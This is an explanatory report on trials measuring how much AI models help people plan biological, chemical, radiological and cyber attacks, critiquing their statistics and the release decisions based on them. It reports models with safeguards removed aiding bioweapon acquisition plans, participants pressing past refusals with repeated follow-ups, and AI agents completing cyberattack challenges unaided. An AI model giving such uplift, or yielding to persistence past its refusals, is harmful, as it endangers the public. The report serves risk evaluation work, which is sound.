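In 2025, Anthropic reported a much larger gain. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

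A ratio of rubric scores depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose the control group averages 20 points out of 80 and the model group averages 50, a ratio of 2.5. If the rubric had 20 more points for things everyone gets right, the averages would be 40 and 70 out of 100, and the ratio would fall to 1.75 with no change in what anyone could do. A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work.

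In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview using a measure closer to whether a procedure would work. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. Earlier groups had averaged 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. That difference is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was less useful, because each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

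No protocol would have worked, and the best one still had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 errors as notable. If the 18 possible errors were independent and equally likely, about 0.7% of protocols would have no errors at an average of 4.3, and about 15% would have none at an average of 1.8. A fall from 6.6 errors to 4.3 would therefore add very few working protocols, although it would leave fewer mistakes for a knowledgeable friend to correct.

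Anthropic has also asked people to devise whole scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Ten biologists tried this with Mythos Preview, and graders rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that five teams of three using Claude Mythos 5 rated its help as moderate to high at most stages, but that every plan had critical gaps. For chemistry, the company reports significant uplift over a control group of non-experts who had only the internet.

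Anthropic got its strongest evidence of CB-2 ability from a harmless task, protecting a crop against an engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team, which the company took as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in knowledge. But a random ranking of the six teams would put generalists in the top two places 20% of the time.

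Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise can compare generalists and specialists who use it but cannot measure how well either would do without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, recommends that the company run such human evaluations on a larger scale.

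### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, is the most detailed published trial of how novices answer biology questions. In it, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as philosophy and political science, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models so that each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long computer task, either with models or without.

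People in the model arm could use several models and check one against another. They had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from the start, and Claude Opus 4 from about halfway through. People in the control arm could use the internet but avoided the AI summaries in search results.

After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a gain of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although the abstract presents it as a ratio of accuracy.

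| Task set | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One DNA-assembly task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which the models didn't help. The researchers had given every participant, including those in the control arm, the published paper that described the method they needed, and finding that paper would otherwise have been a large part of the task. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

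Novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Participants with models answered more accurately but were still often overconfident. When they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% in the control arm.

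The 4.16 is best treated as approximate. Six of the eight task sets depend on the same ten people. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them before, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. A few found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of those benchmarks. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and most of those doing written tasks received hourly pay with no bonus, so expectations and motivation may have affected the result.

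The researchers also concluded that safeguards hardly hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an analysis of what people happened to write, so it is weaker evidence than if 89.6% had reported having no difficulty. It may also include people who only asked questions that the models were willing to answer.

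### Why a model alone can beat a person using it

On most of the task sets, the best model alone outscored novices who had models to help them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. This seems odd, since the novices could have copied the model's answers.

To copy selectively and gain by it, a novice has to be very good at spotting errors. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and a novice alone answers 5% correctly. The novice accepts some of the model's answers and replaces the rest. Replacing a right answer loses a point 95% of the time, while replacing a wrong one gains a point only 5% of the time. More generally, if the model is right with probability m and the novice with probability s, the novice matches the model only when

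(share of wrong answers rejected) / (share of right answers rejected) = m(1 − s) / ((1 − m)s)

Here that ratio is 19. A novice who rejects 30% of the answers at random would score 36.5%, well below the model's 50%.

The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. About 83% tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The participants who checked answers usually knew much less than the models did, which made checking less useful than it normally is.

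Another part of the gap arises because researchers can identify the best model after seeing all the scores, but a participant had to choose one beforehand. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, almost exactly the average for models alone (41.1%).

The novices also clearly outscored the best model alone on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that people add more when questions are less structured. But the gap may simply reflect the test conditions, since participants had web search and found questions from this benchmark and one other online, while the models tested alone answered in one go.

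In Anthropic's virology trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors over five attempts, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by biologists using it. The biologists had doctorates and could presumably judge the model's advice better than a novice could.

A gap of this kind matters for a release decision because it means a trial may understate what users will gain later. People could close much of the gap by learning to trust the model more, or by using software that lets the model do the whole task. But the model's score alone isn't a safe estimate of what they would then achieve, because a novice with a real problem would first have to work out what to ask.

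### Creating a plan and revising one

Amazon ran one of the largest trials of attack planning. Gupta and colleagues tested a model that the company had not yet released, using 527 planning exercises across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. (Their breakdown by group adds up to 531.) More than 2,000 people registered for the study. For most domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the subject. Each participant planned for a fictional attacker with a fixed target and a small budget by filling in a form that covered the stages of an attack.

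There were three groups in each domain, with 35 to 49 exercises per group. Group A planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Group B planned without the model and then stopped. Group C had the model from the start and also stopped after one day. This gives two measures:

gain in creating a plan = average score of C − average score of B and A's first day

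gain in revising a plan = average score of A's second day − average score of A's first day

The first corresponds to someone starting from nothing, the second to someone who has already done what they can with a search engine.

The gain on the second measure includes the effect of extra time. Group A had six hours on the first day and another four on the second, and most people can improve a plan in four more hours without help. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the trial couldn't separate the two effects. Half of Group B could have returned on the second day with only the internet to provide that comparison.

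Between four and six experts graded each plan, without knowing whether a model had helped. Technical experts judged the science, and experts on terrorism and organised crime judged the practical side. Staff removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but in describing how people were assigned to groups, they mention only an attempt to balance the groups' experience with language models.

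To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to equal at least 10% of the scale. That is one point on an 11-point scale, or 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. On at least one measure, both the gain in creating plans and the gain in revising them had to meet these conditions.

This rule makes Amazon less likely to mistake a chance result for uplift, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. If the two comparisons were independent and each had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that greatly helps people create plans but does nothing for those who already have one would not count as providing uplift, although it might be the model that helps novices most.

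Gupta and colleagues report material uplift only in the radiological domain. They found none in the biological or nuclear domains, and in the chemical domain the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but not the science.

The published explanation of the radiological result doesn't show that it met Gupta and colleagues' definition of material uplift. It reports a significant gain on technical measures when people created plans, but doesn't mention a gain when they revised them. The follow-up work listed in the paper likewise includes studying why the model helped people create radiological plans. If revision did not improve enough, the result was still a warning sign, but not material uplift by that definition.

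Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, and plans revised with it 17%. For revision to pass on this measure, the revised plans would have had to average 7% or less before the model's help. Revision could still have passed on another measure, but only one on which writing plans with the model also passed.

Revised plans were worse than plans written with the model from the start, despite the extra time, possibly because people kept the mistakes in their first drafts. Anthropic noticed something similar in its trial of catastrophe scenarios, where Mythos Preview elaborated users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Practical experts, however, rated the revised radiological plans higher, at 28% against 21%. Gupta and colleagues also found significant changes in opposite directions for creating and revising plans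 in at least one domain, so results for one task can't be assumed to apply to the other.

### Expert-level instruction without uplift

The model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, by Amazon's criteria. Experts rated its instruction as equal to or better than that of a teacher with a doctorate in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological, all above the 10% threshold.

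This rating has no control group, so it measures how well the model teaches, not how much the model adds to what a search engine already offers. Participants may also ignore or misunderstand advice, or get excellent help with a stage they could have managed anyway. The chemical and radiological percentages are almost the same, yet Amazon reported material uplift in only one of the two domains, so the quality of instruction was a poor guide to uplift.

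Another criterion was whether the model gave technical instruction, and at least 96% of cases in every domain met it. A conversation counted if one of the model's replies contained a word from each of two lists, with entries such as "steps" on one and "gram" on the other. Harmless instructions, such as a bread recipe, would probably meet this criterion too.

Amazon also compared the experts' estimates of success with how often real plots had led to an attack. Three of 42 known radiological plots had, so the threshold for delivering a weapon was 7%. The model-assisted radiological plans averaged 23%, which exceeded that threshold but would have fallen below the biological threshold of 26% and the chemical threshold of 55%. The radiological domain therefore looks worse partly because past radiological plots rarely succeeded. The comparison also doesn't show what the model contributed, since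 plans written without it might have exceeded the threshold too.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even these probabilities are experts' opinions. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the results of a retest fell below its thresholds.

### Cyberattacks in a test environment

In cybersecurity, researchers can measure success without relying on anyone's opinion. In exercises called capture-the-flag challenges, they hide a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable computer, and a participant who retrieves the text has broken in. Attacking a practice machine harms nobody, whereas carrying out a biological plan to see whether it works would be a crime.

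RAND ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attacks, each made up of several steps. RAND gave a randomly chosen half of them AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

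Most of the gains in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. This fits the idea that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled people, but if novices made up half the sample, the margin of error on their 18-point gain would be roughly 20 points either way.

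Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI helped more by giving people some basic skills, and perhaps enough encouragement to continue, than by assisting throughout the attack. A trial that counted only finished attacks would have missed most of this uplift.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times raise the average for the AI group, and the measured gain in speed will be too small.

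Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured models with their ordinary safeguards, unlike Anthropic's trials with helpful-only versions. An attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people with eight hours and a chatbot had failed the harder ones. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and people helped the agents only by dealing with programs that had stopped responding.

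This is the largest gap in any of these studies between a model alone and people using one, but it can't be attributed solely to the people. The agents used newer models than the participants had, and they could run their own commands while the participants worked through a chat window. One model also built on another model's earlier progress on the same machine, which saved time and money.

The two reports appeared less than a month apart, in May and June 2026. By the time the first came out, a novice who could install Claude Code no longer needed to learn how to carry out a hard attack. Someone who read only that report could reasonably have concluded that such attacks were still beyond novices.

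Immediate feedback probably explains much of the difference from biology. An agent can run an attack, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas nobody in Anthropic's virology trial could find out that a protocol contained a fatal error until a grader read it. The cybersecurity result is clear, but the practice machines had no defenders, and a real company might notice the attack and stop it. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, which would make the tests more realistic but much more expensive.

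Competition results suggest that AI helps skilled teams more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams in a three-day contest run by Hack The Box. Teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The 120 AI-assisted teams were not randomly selected, though.

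### Why the ratios can't be ranked

| Study | Participants | Product | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plans | Viability | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 experts and students | Written work on biological threats | Graded scores | No significant gain after correction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Acquisition plans | Ratio of rubric scores | 2.53 (Opus 4), 1.70 (Sonnet 4) |
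| Anthropic, April 2026 | 12 with the model, 6 without | Virology protocols | Critical errors out of 18 | 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Answers and computer work | Ratio of odds | 4.16 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 exercises | Attack plans | Gains in creating and revising | Material uplift reported in one domain of four |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Working cyberattacks | Difference in completion rate | 18 and 5 points on the easiest attack |

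The table's figures for biology questions (4.16) and acquisition plans (2.53) measure different things, so they don't show that AI helps more with biology questions. A rise from 40% to 80%, for example, is a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 6. Measured by ratio, it is a smaller gain than the rise from 5% to 17% in the study of 57 novices, but measured by odds ratio, it is larger.

The results would not be comparable even if they were all converted to the same statistic, because a correct multiple-choice answer, a point on Deloitte's rubric and a successful break-in are not equal amounts of help towards an attack. The studies also used different models and recruited people whose performance without a model would have differed widely. Gupta and colleagues had in mind a college student who had taken one relevant course, while Anthropic's virology trial recruited people with doctorates.

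Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable than comparisons between trials. Anthropic's figures of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 came from the same kind of task and grading, so Opus 4 was probably the more helpful model. But with only 8 to 10 people in each group, even that ranking could be due to chance.

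## Trials in the laboratory

Graders of a written protocol have to estimate whether it would work, but in a laboratory trial they can measure what the participants made. The largest public trial is Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the February 2026 paper on the trial, cites three earlier hands-on studies: one by Anthropic, one by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the one in which volunteers received invented details about laboratory equipment. According to the paper, such studies had at most ten participants, were short, or both.

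A small pilot can show how a model misleads people, as the study with the invented details did, but it has too few participants to measure uplift.

### How the trial worked

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that companies use to block dangerous conversations. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory.

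The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a procedure themselves and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

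The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Four of its 76 members admitted to using AI tools occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so in those respects their task was easier than an attacker's. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks.

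### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models raising it more than 2.5-fold.

Almost everyone had expected more successes and a larger gain. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The researchers had planned for about 19% and 40%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate.

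| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the bottom row depends on very few people. If success at one core task had been independent of success at the others, the rates in the table would have produced only two or three finishers in the whole trial. Nine people finished, because those who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. Moving one of the nine from the internet group to the model group would have reversed the result.

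The trial is therefore good evidence that most novices could not complete this work in eight weeks, with or without mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

### Cell culture and partial progress

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the success rate was about 14 percentage points higher with models (confidence interval −2 to 28). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. This difference was significant on the researchers' one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. The comparison is less reliable than the one across all participants, since people may have kept attending because their model was helping them.

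People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The researchers conclude that access to models improved performance on this task, but the evidence is stronger for speed than for the share of people who eventually succeeded.

To measure partial progress, the researchers split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group got that far. The exception was completing the cloning task. Active Site's figure of 16 out of 17 comes from a shorter list of steps. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

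Seven of the 22 steps record only that someone had started a task or requested materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, people with models made their first request sooner than the internet group but requested the right materials at about the same rate. Some of the measured progress therefore reflected a greater willingness to begin, much like the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's cybersecurity trial.

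The pooled estimate of about 1.4 for a "typical" task (0.74 to 2.62) makes a large average gain on single tasks unlikely for these novices using these models. Fewer people completed all three core tasks with models, but the same analysis gives a ratio of about 1.3 for those tasks because it also draws on results from the other tasks. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Participants had only short training in using AI and no specially built software to help them.

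### Wrong choices and unskilled hands

The cloning task was the only one in which people with models succeeded less often than people without them. According to the original paper's coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have had what they needed but failed because they lacked practical skill.

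Rodriguez and colleagues checked this in November 2026 by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. In February, METR had listed the problems that researchers still had to solve, including how to find wrong advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts. Rodriguez's team found that many people had requested several items, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The team counted the results for the model group again, based on what each person used in the final attempt.

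| Stage of the cloning task | People with models | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also chose the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had made a choice that ruled out success however good their hands-on skills were. Only 17 failed with materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only people with workable materials and methods raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

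Choosing the materials was done on a computer and required no manual skill, yet the transcripts show that the models often got it wrong. The failures were therefore partly due to bad advice, not only to the novices' poor manual skills. A better model could correct that advice even if the novices' manual skills did not improve.

The recount doesn't show how many of the 31 would otherwise have succeeded. The people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers, so Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate could be as high as 41%. A wrong choice also doesn't always mean the advice was wrong, since the participant could have misunderstood a correct answer or left out details the model needed.

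These counts cover only people with models, so they don't give a new estimate of uplift. The original paper used the same loose definition of "correct materials" for both groups, and some people in the internet group may also have requested the right items but used the wrong ones. If this happened equally often in both groups, the models' advice was no worse than what people found by searching, but if it was less common in the internet group, the models may have misled people on this task. Fourteen of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, but comparing hands-on skill between the groups would require knowing how many of the 76 had made workable choices.

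### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better. This may help novices more than added knowledge would, because novices often don't know which details to include. The researchers infer that a future trial could find greater uplift.

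That inference is reasonable, but it rests on the quality of the advice and not on what people achieved with it. If all 31 people who made wrong choices had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have succeeded at cloning instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, and cloning was only one of the three core tasks. Only 14 people with models succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone had succeeded at cloning, at most 14 of the 77 could have completed all three tasks, unless the time they saved had helped them with the others.

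Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria. A reliable protocol removes one cause of failure, but the finding doesn't show how many novices could carry it out.

Repeating the trial with newer models would answer the question more directly, and Active Site says it is committed to doing so. According to METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year. METR expects later trials to go faster because researchers have learned how to run them.

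### The argument from tacit knowledge

Some readers thought the trial's result confirmed that tacit knowledge protects the public from novices, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. Tacit knowledge can offer lasting protection only if causing harm requires it, text cannot convey it, and feedback from a model cannot replace practice.

The argument that harmful work requires tacit knowledge is that delicate experiments often go wrong, and a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why and what to change next time. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

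Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
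| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require that judgement. They therefore disagree with Imperiale partly about which harm a novice would attempt, and a general claim about tacit knowledge can't settle that question.

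They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year, as evidence that basic skills are within reach. Most of those students presumably had teachers and a working laboratory, so the numbers show that the skills are common, but not that someone can learn them alone. The trial is better evidence on that point. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks. These results are more consistent with skills that vary in difficulty than with a single barrier.

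The trial also lends some support to the claim that text can't convey practical skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than a written explanation.

SecureBio replies that much of what people call tacit knowledge goes beyond bodily skill and includes expert judgement that people could write down but seldom do. It adds that training material for basic techniques is already plentiful. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, arguing from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Examples of good guidance don't show that a novice could follow it or would have done worse with a search engine.

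YouTube's popularity suggests that text is a poor way to teach some skills, but also that anyone with an internet connection can learn them from videos. The more of the missing skill people can learn from free videos, the less protection the need for tacit knowledge offers, and the less a model adds.

The remaining claim is that feedback from a model can't replace practice. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet no more of them finished than in the internet group. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to find them less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Many people also gave the models little information, since 40% of the model group never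 uploaded an image.

Rodriguez and colleagues agree that a protocol from a chatbot is unlikely to turn a novice into an expert, but they think repeated feedback could still make someone "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a threat. The trial can't rule this out, because much of the feedback was wrong.

Feedback probably can't replace practice, but an attacker can practise, and a model adds to the danger if it reduces how much practice a novice needs. The cell-culture results suggest that even the models of 2025 did this for one well-documented skill. There is no comparable evidence for expert judgement, which takes years to acquire and could hardly be measured in an eight-week trial.

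Automation could let some users avoid the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but other people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without living cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work this way. A novice would also need access to such a laboratory, whose operators could check who was making a request and why.

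## Deciding from the evidence

After testing, a developer may have a benchmark score, a ratio from a trial with nine people in each group, and several experts' opinions of long conversations with the model. Evaluators write an argument for a verdict and use each result to support part of it, because no formula combines these results into one number. An average would mislead, since failure at a single step that every attacker needs can outweigh success at ten others.

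### Arguing that a model is incapable

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it would add little to the harm even if it never refused and an attacker used it well. A developer that can show this doesn't have to show that its safeguards work. This incapability argument needs four premises, and it fails if a critic refutes any one of them.

| Premise | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| The tests cover steps for which every attacker needs the model | Another route to the same harm, or an attacker who can do the failed step unaided |
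| Elicitation brought out about as much as an attacker could | One better result, by a method within the attacker's means |
| The margin below the threshold allows for improvement until the next test | Elicitation that improves faster than expected, or published weights that nobody can recall |
| The control group had what the attacker would have without the model | A control group with better or worse tools than the claim assumes |

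Tests often cover fewer risks than the conclusions drawn from them. OpenAI has a single risk category for biological and chemical weapons and uses biological tests to judge both, because biological threats could be more severe. Prioritizing biology is sensible, but a model that is poor at virology may still be good at chemistry. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

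Claude Mythos 5 shows how elicitation can affect a result. It scored 0.77 on a long virology task, slightly below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric. If so, asking for fuller answers might have raised the score above 0.80, the level Anthropic treats as notable. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that human participants in an RNA sequence design task had 2 to 10 times the resources that the newer Mythos 5.1 received.

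The necessary margin depends on how long a verdict has to last. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a rule that called for full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of better elicitation. A developer can also carry an old verdict over to a new model. Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the company wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8, so the risk profile in the older report carried over. This works if the older verdict was right and the new model is no better at any step that matters, but a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one such step.

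The premise about the baseline can be false even in a well-run trial. Anthropic defined its 2025 threshold relative to the tools of 2023, but the control group in its trial used the internet as it was at the time, so the trial may have understated the uplift.

If an evaluator gives each of the four premises an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 66% chance of being sound. If any premise is false, the developer still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

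### Acting without an answer

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divided its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a capability threshold, while a rule-in test can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve trials with people. A model can therefore score too high for Anthropic to rule out a capability long before anyone has shown that the model has it.

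Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy at the time, stricter safeguards applied to a model that had reached a threshold and also to one that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Under this rule, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough for the ordinary safeguards.

The reason for such a rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when

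q × L > C

If L is 100 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly want trials to have 95% power instead of the usual 80%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. This increase in power requires about two-thirds more participants, by the formula for comparing two success rates.

C can be large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. Dangerous work can look like ordinary research, so a filter that stops a skilled attacker also stops many honest biologists.

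Taking precautions can also leave open whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards, it may analyse this question in less detail, since less depends on the answer. This is reasonable for a company that hosts its own model, but less helpful to a developer who is about to publish the weights of a similar model and wants to know the answer.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

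In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include stronger security against theft of the weights and classifiers that block help with weapons. The company's evidence on biology was mixed.

| Evidence | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of acquisition plans | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |
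| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Getting past checks on DNA orders | A workable design that evades several checks | None |
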